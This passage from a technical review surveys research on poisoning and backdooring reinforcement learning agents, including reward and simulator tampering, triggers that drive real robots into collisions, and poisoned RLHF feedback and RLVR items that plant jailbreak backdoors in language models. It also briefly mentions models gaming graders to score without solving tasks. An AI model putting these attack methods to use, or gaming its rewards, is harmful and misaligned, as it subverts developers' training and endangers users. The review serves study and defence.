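In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) consider an attacker who can adjust physical settings of the training environment but doesn't know how these affect the transitions or how the victim learns. The attacker sees the victim's states and actions but not its rewards. A neural network compresses each recorded episode into a short list of numbers that captures both the victim's behaviour and the environment's response. The attacker then learns to change the settings so that this list resembles the one for the target behaviour, and is penalised for large changes.

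In a hilly grid world, the attacker changed the height of the cells to make a victim walk along the border instead of taking the best path. The attack worked about as well as an earlier one that required full knowledge of the environment. A stronger penalty made the changes smaller but more difficult to learn. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced their size by about 10%, and training took 800 attack episodes instead of 300. (Xu and colleagues also report the share of settings altered, between 40% and 54%. These figures are always the size of the change divided by about 40, so they probably measure how large the changes were, not how many settings changed.)

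In LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, the attacker controlled the wind during training to make the victim hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. The attacker adjusted the wind every 80 episodes, and a DQN victim learned to hover after two adjustments. A strategy the attacker learned on a DQN agent also worked on PPO after three adjustments and on a simpler algorithm after ten. The victims kept hovering after Xu and colleagues restored the normal wind.

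The attacker needs a lot of practice beforehand. In each attack episode in the grid world, a stand-in learner starts from scratch while the attacker adjusts the terrain. Learning the strategy took 23 hours of computing, and carrying it out took 30 seconds. To prepare this way, an attacker needs both interaction access and control over the settings of a practice environment.

### Poisoning through another agent's behaviour

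In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker controls another agent, the victim's peer, while the victim is learning, whereas the victim in the attacks of Gleave and colleagues had stopped learning. The attacker influences the victim's rewards and transitions only through the peer's behaviour, without altering any signal, and the victim learns the best response to that behaviour. The attack cost is how far the peer's behaviour departs from its normal policy.

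Suppose, for example, that the goalkeeper in the earlier penalty game normally dives left and right equally often, but dives left 55% of the time during training. Shots to the right then score 55% of the time and shots to the left only 45%. The kicker learns to shoot right every time, and a different goalkeeper can exploit that later. But no goalkeeper could teach the kicker to shoot wide of the goal, because at least one side always offers a better chance of scoring.

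Peer poisoning is not always possible. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether it is possible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do this efficiently in every case. The problem becomes manageable if the peer affects only the victim's rewards, not the transitions, and the victim visits every state under the target policy.

In one experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, the victim decides how much stock a warehouse buys, and the attacker controls customer demand, which normally varies at random from zero to nine items. The attacker wants the victim to buy up to seven items and no more. The researchers' search method achieved this with smaller changes to demand than simpler methods needed. The attack became harder when the attacker controlled only part of the demand.

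This attacker needs only a role in the victim's training environment, not write access to its training signals. Preparing the attack requires more access. The method for small problems uses a full model of the environment, including the victim's rewards. The method for larger problems trains a simulated victim alongside the peer, which requires interaction access.

### When no cheap attack exists

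The two-action attack works because the attacker can change the good action's reward without affecting the learner's estimate of the target action. Many learners generalise between actions, which may make this impossible. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for linear Markov decision processes. In these, each state-action pair has d numerical features, φ(s, a). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a) · θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them.

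They call an environment attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in nearly all of T episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To test this, they look for false weights θ′ that put the target actions ahead by the largest possible gap ε, under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under θ′ exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
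- The rewards of the target actions stay the same, so φ · θ′ = φ · θ for those actions.
- The weights are not too large: ‖θ′‖₂ ≤ √d.

Standard software can solve this convex optimisation problem efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The environment is attackable if and only if the largest gap, ε*, is positive. In that case the attacker reports rewards based on θ′ whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows that policy, as in the two-action example.

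Suppose a recommendation service describes films by their shares of comedy and drama. A comedy has the features (1, 0), a drama (0, 1) and a mixed film (½, ½). The reward is 0.7 for the comedy and 0.3 for the drama, so it is 0.5 for the mixed film. An attacker wants the service to recommend the mixed film. Whatever the weights, the mixed film's reward is the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. The attacker's best option is to set all three rewards to 0.5, which gives ε* = 0 and leaves the learner with no reason to prefer the mixed film.

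The gap can also be negative. Suppose the target policy recommends the mixed film on weekdays and the comedy at weekends. The comedy's weekend reward has to stay at 0.7. Since the same weights apply on weekdays, the comedy beats the mixed film by 0.2 then, and ε* = −0.2. An attacker could report a low reward whenever the service recommended the comedy on a weekday, but the service would still learn the comedy's true value at weekends and apply it on weekdays. To prevent this, the attacker would have to keep falsifying the weekend rewards or the mixed film's, and the total amount of falsification would grow in proportion to time.

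The general proof uses the same idea. If an attack could succeed with little change to the rewards, the learner would receive mostly true rewards for the target actions and still prefer those actions. Its learned weights would then satisfy the three conditions with a gap of at least zero, which is impossible if ε* is negative. When ε* is exactly zero, the argument covers only false rewards that follow some set of weights θ′.

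Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call environments without a positive gap "intrinsically robust", but the robustness also depends on the learner. They prove that one standard algorithm, LSVI-UCB, resists attacks that involve little tampering. A learner that kept separate weekday and weekend averages for each film would not generalise between them, and the attacker could steer it with as little tampering as in the two-action example.

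Limits on the false rewards can also protect a learner that doesn't generalise. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and the target action's true reward is 0, the attacker can't make another action look worse than the target. Raising the target action's reward would work, but the attacker would have to do so in almost every round.

### Testing the condition

Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to find approximately linear descriptions of three tasks. Their attackers tried to make HalfCheetah run backwards, the car in MountainCar climb the opposite hill, and a pendulum stay at 90 degrees instead of upright. Each training run produced a different description, which they classed as attackable or robust using the condition. They collected 100 of each kind per task and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

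| Task | Classed as attackable: cost levelled off | Classed as attackable: attacker reached its goal | Classed as robust: cost kept growing | Classed as robust: attacker missed its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The condition predicted most outcomes correctly, but attackers still reached their goal in 7% to 12% of the cases it classed as robust. The same task could fall into either class, so a "robust" result applies only to one learned description of the task, not to the task itself. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment.

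They also give a black-box attack for an attacker who doesn't know the rewards or transitions. The attacker first uses false rewards to make the target policy look best, then estimates from the victim's behaviour how large the permanent penalties must be. Over T episodes, the total cost grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average cost per episode takes 16 times as many episodes.

This result requires a learner that builds a model of the environment and is optimistic about whatever it hasn't tried. The attacker must know the features and be able to gather enough data. Episodes must start within a chosen set of states, and none of the actions being compared may lead outside that set. The theorem also assumes that the first stage succeeds. If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out that this proves only that their method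 failed with the available data. A different attack might still work, so an owner can't treat a failed black-box attack as evidence that the system is safe.

### Learning to discount false rewards

If an attacker falsifies every reward for the good action, a learner that relies only on rewards can't recover, because it receives the same data as it would in an environment where the good action's true reward is 0.3. A defence therefore needs either some true rewards or prior knowledge of what rewards are plausible.

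Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, study reward poisoning against a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which reads a history of its actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. It learns a new task from this history without changing its parameters. False rewards can therefore mislead it even after training has ended, when an ordinary policy no longer learns from rewards.

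AT-DPT is an agent trained on 200 tasks at once, with a separate attacker for each. The attackers learned to lower the agent's true return by falsifying its rewards, while the agent learned to predict the best action from the falsified history. In the main test, the agent chose 500 times among five options with average rewards between 0 and 1, and the attacker altered each reward with probability 0.4.

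The table shows regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard method that balances exploring options with choosing the one that looks best, and crUCB is an existing method designed to withstand false rewards.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random false rewards | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
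| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT had by far the lowest regret against trained attackers but the highest against random false rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it does well partly because it has learned what normal tasks look like. The attacker's budget was large enough to subtract 3 from one option's reward. An option with a true average reward of 0.9 would then appear to average −0.3, but a single reading of −2.1 is implausible when the true average is between 0 and 1 and the noise is small.

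An attacker that adapted to the agent's behaviour during the test raised AT-DPT's regret to 88. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37, but raised regret without an attack from about 14 to 21. The defence also lowered reward without an attack in a small grid world with two goals, where AT-DPT earned 267 points per episode and DPT earned 307. Under attackers trained against each agent, AT-DPT earned 242 and DPT earned 144.

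The training also requires someone to supply the best action for every task. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of these actions with the second-best action, AT-DPT's regret under attack rose from 24 to 41. Their attackers only tried to lower the return and could not choose which rewards to alter. The attacker in the two-action example changes 2% of the rewards, but these include every reward for the good action. AT-DPT's results against attacks on a random 40% of rewards don't show that it would withstand this targeted attack.

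## Backdoors planted in training, with and without access to rewards

A backdoored agent misbehaves only when it observes a trigger, unlike an agent that learned from poisoned rewards, which misbehaves all the time, so its owner may notice when testing it. The attacker wants the victim to take a chosen target action, a⁺, whenever the trigger is present, and to perform as well as an unattacked agent otherwise. Suppose a CartPole agent receives a fifth reading, a warning light that is normally 0. An attacker could train the agent to push the cart left whenever the light is 1, whichever way the pole leans, and to balance the pole normally otherwise.

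### Measuring obedience and normal performance

Write δ(s) for state s with the trigger added, and π⁺ for the poisoned policy. The attack success rate is the average of

π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

over many states s. Testers usually run normal episodes, add the trigger to each observation and record how likely the victim would be to take the target action. If actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, any action close enough to the target counts as a success. To check that the victim otherwise performs normally, testers compare its benign return with the return of an agent trained without poisoning. The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training steps at which the attacker shows the trigger. A low rate is harder to notice and interferes less with the normal task.

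A backdoor's success rate should be compared with how often an ordinary agent takes the target action. An ordinary CartPole agent pushes left about half the time, so if the target action is pushing left, a success rate of 50% would mean the backdoor had failed. The rate also doesn't measure damage. A single wrong push rarely topples the pole, so the adversarial regret depends on when the attacker shows the trigger and for how long.

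### TrojDRL: a fixed bonus for obeying

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) plants backdoors in agents that play Atari games. The trigger is a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds the patch to the observation, waits for the victim's action and replaces the reward with +1 for the target action or −1 for any other.

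A "strong" attacker, such as a company hired to train the agent, can replace the agent's actions as well as change its observations and rewards. This attacker forces the target action at half of the steps where the trigger appears and a different action at the other half, so the agent experiences the rewards for both. A "weak" attacker, such as the supplier of a tampered environment, can change only observations and rewards. Both attackers must be able to change the rewards, but neither needs to read them.

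The attacker poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. In six games, the victims took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. When the patch was constantly present in Breakout, a victim lost a life after about 25 steps, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent.

Later tests of TrojDRL gave mixed results. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates of 99% or more on three Atari games but only 27% to 33% on Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. An agent choosing at random among Breakout's four actions would score 25%. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) measured over 98% on both Breakout and Qbert, but it used a different learning algorithm and larger false rewards, so TrojDRL's success evidently depends on such details.

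### Why a fixed bonus can fail

Suppose the warning light comes on while the CartPole pole is falling to the right. As before, pushing right has a Q-value of about 99, while pushing left ends the episode after ten steps and has a Q-value of 9.6. TrojDRL's penalty lowers the value of pushing right to about 97. Its bonus has no effect because the true reward for every step is already +1. The victim therefore still does better by ignoring the light. The attacker would need a bonus and a penalty of about 45 each to change that.

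Rathbun and colleagues (2024) prove that no fixed bonus c works in every task. In one of their examples, obeying the trigger earns c once, while ignoring it leads to a state where the agent earns c at every step. If the agent gives later rewards enough weight, ignoring the trigger brings more total reward, however large c is.

A fixed bonus can also spoil the victim's normal behaviour. In another example, the agent can reach its goal by a short path or a long one. The agent gets a bonus in each triggered state, so it learns to take the long path, where it will see the trigger more often.

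### SleeperNets: editing finished episodes

TrojDRL's attacker has to choose each false reward during the step, before knowing what will happen next. The SleeperNets attacker waits until the episode is over, then edits the record before the victim learns from it. At a few chosen steps, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation and changes the reward to

r̂ₜ = ±c − γV̂(sₜ₊₁)

with +c for the target action and −c for any other. V̂(sₜ₊₁) is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. Subtracting it cancels everything that happened later, so the return from a triggered step is always c or −c.

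In the CartPole example with c = 1, a victim that pushes left receives a false reward of −7.6, followed by rewards worth 8.6, for a total of 1. A victim that pushes right receives −99, followed by rewards worth 98, for a total of −1, so pushing left is now better even though the pole falls. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so that passing through a triggered state doesn't change the value of the states before it.

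Rathbun and colleagues (2024) prove that the best policy under these rewards always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears and is also the best policy for the original task when it doesn't. The proof uses exact values, which the attacker can only estimate from the recorded episode. In practice, the attack reached a 100% success rate on six tasks, including highway merging, Bitcoin trading and a simulated robot car, with poisoning budgets of 0.005% to 0.5%. The victims kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. TrojDRL without forced actions reached a 57% success rate on the merging task. In a racing game, it reached 73% but cut the return without the trigger to 27% of normal.

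These are each attack's best results from several settings, averaged over three training runs. With smaller false rewards, SleeperNets succeeded only about 30% of the time on the merging task.

### Q-Incept: changing the recorded action

A reward of −99 is easy to detect in a task where the only true reward is +1. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which would erase most of the change. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) therefore requires every false reward to stay within the range of the true ones.

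Both earlier attacks fail under this limit in the CartPole example, because a false reward between 0 and 1 can't outweigh a loss of about 90 points. Forcing the victim to push left doesn't help either, because it gives the victim more experience of pushing left and seeing the pole fall.

The Q-Incept attacker instead changes the record of what the victim did. Suppose the victim pushed right and kept the pole up for another 490 steps. The attacker edits the record to show that the light was on and the victim pushed left. Training on this record raises the value of pushing left when the light is on, because the record now pairs that action with the good outcome of pushing right. The attacker changes only the stored data, so the false action never takes place in the environment.

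To find suitable steps, the attacker trains a Q-network on the victim's own records. The attacker then adds the trigger to steps where the victim's action was unusually good or unusually bad. If the action was good, the attacker relabels it as the target action and reports the highest reward seen so far. If it was bad, the attacker leaves it unchanged and reports the lowest reward, unless it is the target action. This makes non-target actions look worse when the trigger is present.

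The table shows success rates when all three attacks must keep their rewards within range. In CAGE-2, the agent defends a simulated computer network.

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
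| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% |

When the attacker skipped the relabelling on CAGE-2, the attack's success rate fell below 5%, so most of the effect there comes from the false actions. The merging task was the hardest to attack, even with one training step in ten poisoned. Rathbun and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is partly because all its rewards are positive, so the attacker can't impose a penalty.

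### Daze: a simulator that never touches the rewards

SleeperNets and Q-Incept both need write access to the victim's stored training data. Rathbun and colleagues (2024) argued that this takes no more access than changing signals step by step, since both kinds of attacker are already inside the training computer. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, consider changing stored data more demanding, because it often requires malware that can reach the computer's memory.

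In this threat model, the attacker only writes the simulator. Robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive actions and return states, and the victim's own code often computes the rewards from those states. In that case, the simulator's developer has no read or write access to the rewards and may not know what task the victim is learning.

The attack, called Daze, works as follows:

1. The simulator runs normally, but with probability β it adds the trigger to the state it returns.
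2. If the victim responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't advance. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the victim chooses again as it normally would.
3. If the victim responds with any other action, the simulator ignores it and carries out random actions for several steps. During this time, the victim is "dazed", and the simulator marks its observations to show this.

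The number of random steps is k times the distance between the victim's action and the target, rounded up. With k = 8, choosing the wrong button in a game leads to eight random steps. For a motor command between −1 and 1, choosing the opposite extreme from the target leads to 16. Commands closer to the target lead to fewer, so the victim can improve gradually.

The table compares what each attacker needs during the victim's training.

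| Attack | Reads | Alters | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weak attacker | Actions | Observations and rewards | During each step |
| SleeperNets | Finished episodes, including rewards | Observations and rewards | After each episode |
| Q-Incept | Finished episodes, including rewards | Observations, recorded actions and rewards | After each episode |
| Daze | States and actions | Observations and transitions | During each step |

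Daze needs no access to rewards, but its attacker controls everything else in the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues' transition-poisoning attack also left rewards unchanged, but its attacker had to know the task's rewards and transitions in advance, whereas Daze uses the same rule for every task.

### Why obeying becomes the best policy

Suppose the pole is upright early in a CartPole episode when the light comes on, and that eight random pushes would make it fall one time in ten. If the victim pushes left, it returns to the same state and can carry on balancing, which is worth about 99 points. Pushing right is worth only about 90 points, because one time in ten the random pushes end the episode almost at once. Pushing left is therefore better, even though all the rewards are genuine.

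The target action is harmless during training because the simulator never carries it out. In deployment, nothing intercepts the action, so the real cart moves left.

The general argument starts from a fact about averages. In any state, the best action is worth at least as much as an action chosen at random:

max Q(s, a) ≥ average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

Rathbun and colleagues (2026) make the slightly stronger assumption that an optimal policy never acts at random. Being forced to take random actions then always lowers the victim's return, and the victim can avoid this only by taking the target action when the trigger appears. They prove that every optimal policy in the tampered simulator does so whenever the trigger appears. A victim that always takes the target action is never forced to act at random, so apart from the triggers it experiences the ordinary task. Its best policy for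 ordinary states is therefore also the best policy in an untampered simulator.

The assumption holds for most practical tasks but not all. In the penalty game described earlier, a kicker facing a perfect goalkeeper should shoot left or right at random, so being dazed would not make it do worse. The assumption can also fail in just a few states, for example where two paths are equally long. The attack can still work there if the random actions might take the victim to a state where its choices matter.

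The working version differs slightly from the theory because a victim that obeys spends one extra step standing still. In CartPole, that step would earn an extra point. In MountainCar, where the victim loses a point at every step, it would lose one point by obeying and eight by taking eight random steps.

### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tested Daze on three MuJoCo tasks with PPO victims and a poisoning rate of 1%. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to touch a given point. The target action was −1 for every joint, which makes the robots fall over or stop moving. The trigger was an extra number added to the state, like the warning light. The table shows success rates, with benign returns in brackets.

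| Attack | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | 92.4% (1,628) | 94.1% (2,322) | 98.5% (−5.1) |
| TrojDRL, adapted | 20.3% (604) | 25.6% (985) | 65.5% (−15.8) |
| SleeperNets, adapted | 3.3% (1,511) | 7.5% (1,932) | 0.0% (−5.3) |
| No poisoning | – (1,736) | – (2,085) | – (−5.4) |

Daze did much better than the two attacks that could alter rewards. But those attacks were designed for discrete actions, such as button presses in a game, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous ones. The two attacks' low scores may reflect a poor adaptation more than a weakness of reward poisoning. Daze also disturbs more of the training than its poisoning rate suggests. On HalfCheetah, the victim was dazed for another 2% of steps beyond those counted in the poisoning rate. But Rathbun and colleagues report that higher poisoning rates did not improve the other two attacks.

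The length of the random spells, k, affected the attack's success rate more than how often the trigger appeared. On Hopper, with a poisoning rate of 1%, the success rate was 40% for k = 1, 70% for k = 4 and 92% for k = 8. With k = 4, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% lowered the success rate from 89% to 55%. The proof shows only that the best policy follows the trigger, and a victim may fail to learn that policy if the penalty is weak or the training is unstable.

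Daze's success also depended on the learning algorithm. It succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all three tasks against TD3, which updates its value estimates from the estimated value of the next state. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 quickly assigns a low value to dazed states and therefore to the actions that lead there. Against DQN, the success rate on Breakout was 74% with 0.3% poisoning and 90% with 1%.

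On Atari games with PPO victims, all the attacks did well:

| Attack | Qbert | Frogger | Pacman | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Q-Incept | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDRL | 88.2% | 95.7% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Rathbun and colleagues say that every attack in this table used a poisoning rate of 0.3%. However, TrojDRL's figures for Qbert and Breakout are identical to results in the SleeperNets paper at 0.03%, and all four benign returns for Q-Incept match results in the Q-Incept paper at 0.05% or 0.1%. The table shows that Daze works on these games, but it isn't a reliable basis for ranking the attacks.

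### The robot trials

Rathbun and colleagues (2026) also trained agents in PyBullet and ran them on real robots. In one task, a small wheeled robot must wait at a crossing until another robot has passed. In the other, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both agents get their observations from a depth camera. The trigger was a plus-shaped object, which the researchers cut out of foam and hung from the ceiling for the real trials.

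In simulation, Daze succeeded 92% of the time at the crossing and 93% in the waiter task, with benign returns 5% and 11% below normal. The adapted version of SleeperNets succeeded 99.8% of the time at the crossing, but its average benign return was a third below normal.

In the real-world tests, the wheeled robot waited correctly without the foam shape but drove into the other robot when the shape was there. The waiter robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues say this is, as far as they know, the first time a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent has caused harmful behaviour on real robots.

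The hardware evidence is a few recorded runs, with no reported success rate. The researchers also built the simulated rooms to match the real ones closely, with plain walls to keep out background objects. The trials show that a backdoor can still work after the move from simulator to robot, but not how often it would work in an ordinary building.

### Looking for the backdoor

The simplest defence is to check that rewards stay within their normal range. This catches SleeperNets and large fixed bonuses, but not Q-Incept, which keeps its altered rewards within that range, or Daze, which doesn't change rewards.

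Another defence searches the training data for samples that produce a separate cluster of unusual patterns inside the network. When Kiourti and colleagues tried it, 20,000 poisoned samples among 80 million were too few to form a cluster. They also tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network without any training data. It found roughly the right patch in a Breakout agent with a single target action, but failed on an agent trained to act at random when triggered.

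State sanitisation tries to remove the trigger from each observation before the agent sees it. The defender uses a singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in a set of clean observations, then strips whatever doesn't fit them from each new observation. On Qbert, this cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18% while keeping the normal return high. Rathbun and colleagues (2025) then had the attacker run the same procedure and train the victim to respond to what was left of the trigger after cleaning. No setting of the defence then stopped the attack without ruining the agent's normal play.

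Two further defences, BIRD and SHINE, repair agents that may contain a backdoor. Vyas and colleagues found that both worked on TrojDRL agents, which scored at least 20 in Pong after repair. Neither worked against an attack that needs no access to training, in which the attacker edits the finished network to turn one neuron per layer into a switch that responds to the trigger. Those agents still scored about −20 after repair.

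Retraining may also fail if the source of the backdoor remains. Vyas and colleagues describe a malicious version of the software component that stores an agent's recent experience. Any agent trained with this component acquires the backdoor, so an owner who retrains with the same software would plant it again. They base this claim on how the attack works and did not test it against the defences.

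Defences that need clean data face the same difficulty when the simulator is malicious. The owner's "clean" observations would come from that simulator and might include the trigger, and retraining in it would repeat the attack. As of February 2026, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) knew of no defence that directly applied to Daze. They recommend simulators whose code the owner can inspect, though an inspection may miss the attack. Robot developers often add random noise to observations and actions to prepare agents for the real world, and an attacker could hide the trigger and the random actions among these features.

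An owner might still find a baseline elsewhere, such as a second simulator or recordings from the real robot. In the version of Daze that Rathbun and colleagues tested, the simulator also returns the same state twice each time the victim takes the target action, even if the robot was moving. The check described earlier, for observations that break the rules of motion, could detect this. Rathbun and colleagues did not test such a check, and an attacker might be able to disguise the repetition.

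### Adversarial Cheap Talk: messages with no new information

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker with far less control than a simulator's developer. The attacker can only append a message to the victim's observations, as an advertiser might by renting a digital billboard that appears in a self-driving car's training images. The victim still observes the whole true state. The message is a function f(s) of that state, and f stays fixed while the victim trains. The attacker can't change the transitions or rewards, and can't see the victim's actions or parameters.

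Such messages have no effect on a victim that keeps a separate table entry for each state. The victim always sees state s with the same message, so the pair (s, f(s)) only relabels s. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the output for others, and the attacker chooses messages that make these side effects harmful.

Lu and colleagues search for f with an evolutionary method. They train many simulated victims from scratch, each with a slightly different f, and measure how well each victim performs over its whole training. They then shift f towards the versions that served the attacker best, and repeat.

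PPO victims trained with the resulting messages earned much less reward than normal on CartPole, two other control tasks and a simplified Breakout. In CartPole, the network's learning from early steps in an episode interfered with its learning from later ones. The same method could also find messages that made victims learn faster.

### Control after training, and the cost of preparing it

In other experiments, Lu and colleagues (2023) used the messages to plant a backdoor. The attacker develops two functions together, one to choose the messages during training and one to choose them afterwards. The second function steers the victim continuously towards a goal rather than triggering a single fixed action. Goals included moving the CartPole cart to a random point on the track and making a robot arm reach for the wrong circle.

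The attacker came close to the performance of an agent trained directly for the attacker's goal, without practising on that victim. This was possible because the training messages made different victims respond alike. Across ten Pendulum victims, the same message produced nearly the same action. When the training messages were random in the robot-arm task, even an attacker who could practise on the finished victim fell short of full control.

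Preparing the attack requires much more than the ability to append messages. For CartPole, Lu and colleagues trained 8,192 simulated victims at a time for 1,024 rounds, or 8,388,608 in total. The attacker therefore needs to be able to interact with a copy of the environment and have a good idea of how the victim learns. The simulated victims used PPO, as did the victims in the tests.

The CartPole preparation took two hours on four graphics processors, because the environment is simple enough to run thousands of copies on each one. The longest preparation, for the robot arm, took 20 hours. With a more realistic simulator, the method would need far more computation. The MuJoCo victims in the Daze tests each trained for two million steps. Training 8.4 million of them would take about 17 trillion steps, or more than six months at a million steps per second.

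Lu and colleagues suggest defending against this attack by removing inputs that an outsider could control and the task doesn't need. An owner who knows the task well may be able to identify these inputs. Identifying them automatically would be harder, because each message depends on the true state and so looks relevant to the task.

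## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, beginning with the prompt the model is given, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to its answer. Control agents such as the CartPole agent usually begin reinforcement learning with random parameters, but a language model starts with behaviour learned in earlier stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. An attacker can therefore plant a behaviour before reinforcement learning begins.

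### Rewards from preferences and from checks

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model r(p, x), which scores answer x to prompt p. The loss for each pair is

log(1 + exp(r(p, x_rejected) − r(p, x_chosen)))

The reward model's loss is 0.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one. Swapping the labels raises the loss to 2.13, and training pushes the two scores in the wrong direction. The developer then trains the language model, usually with PPO, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

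For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer against a reference or run tests on it. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and its usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and answer i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 point, its advantage is 1.73 and the others each get −0.58. GRPO makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

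### What outsiders supply

For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments. A task is a prompt plus a grader that scores the result, and an environment is where the model works, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping site. Specialised startups sell both, as do Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly data labelled by people. Software companies probably help build environments based on their own products. AI developers also build environments themselves, and one founder said they had recently been doing more of this.

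A supplier who writes the grader for a task decides what earns a reward, and so has write access to that task's rewards. Buyers check graders for accidental loopholes, because models find ways to score without solving the task, but a deliberate loophole could be harder to find.

An outsider might also break into a supplier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in April 2026. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. The reports describe stolen data but contain no evidence that anyone altered training data. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune to build environments for AI agents, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments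 for AI agents*.

### Poisoned human feedback

The annotators who compare answers are also outsiders, and one of them could be an attacker. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the model to refuse harmful requests normally but obey any that contain the trigger.

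The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 conversations), a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer answer in only 43% of triggered test pairs, compared with 73% without poisoning. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. Getting the backdoor into the language model took about 5% poisoned data (some 2,100 conversations), which Rando and Tramèr say might be impractical, though 3% was enough if PPO went through the data twice or if the backdoor covered a single topic.

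PPO probably resists the attack because the annotator neither writes nor labels the answers the model produces at that stage, so the attack depends on the reward model scoring them as intended. The experiments assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, so 5% may not be enough against a more careful developer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers a more limited attacker, who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. It cites a theoretical analysis that also found that misleading RLHF may take many poisoned preferences.

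### Backdoors through verifiable rewards

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO with rule-based rewards for checkable answers resists preference poisoning by design, because it uses no outside preference labels. It does avoid those labels, but the prompts may still come from outside.

In *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds items to the training set but does not change the program that checks the answers. Each poisoned item combines an ordinary checkable problem with a harmful request, so that a model can't refuse the request and still solve the problem. The model therefore gets the full reward if it complies and solves the problem, and none if it refuses. The checker works correctly throughout, since it is only meant to check the solution.

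GRPO can reinforce compliance with harmful requests only if the model sometimes complies. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models occasionally do if asked enough times. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim model, and instead tests candidate items on surrogate models and keeps those with the most mixed results, since items that always earn the same reward provide no training signal. Without this selection, the attack's success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 43%.

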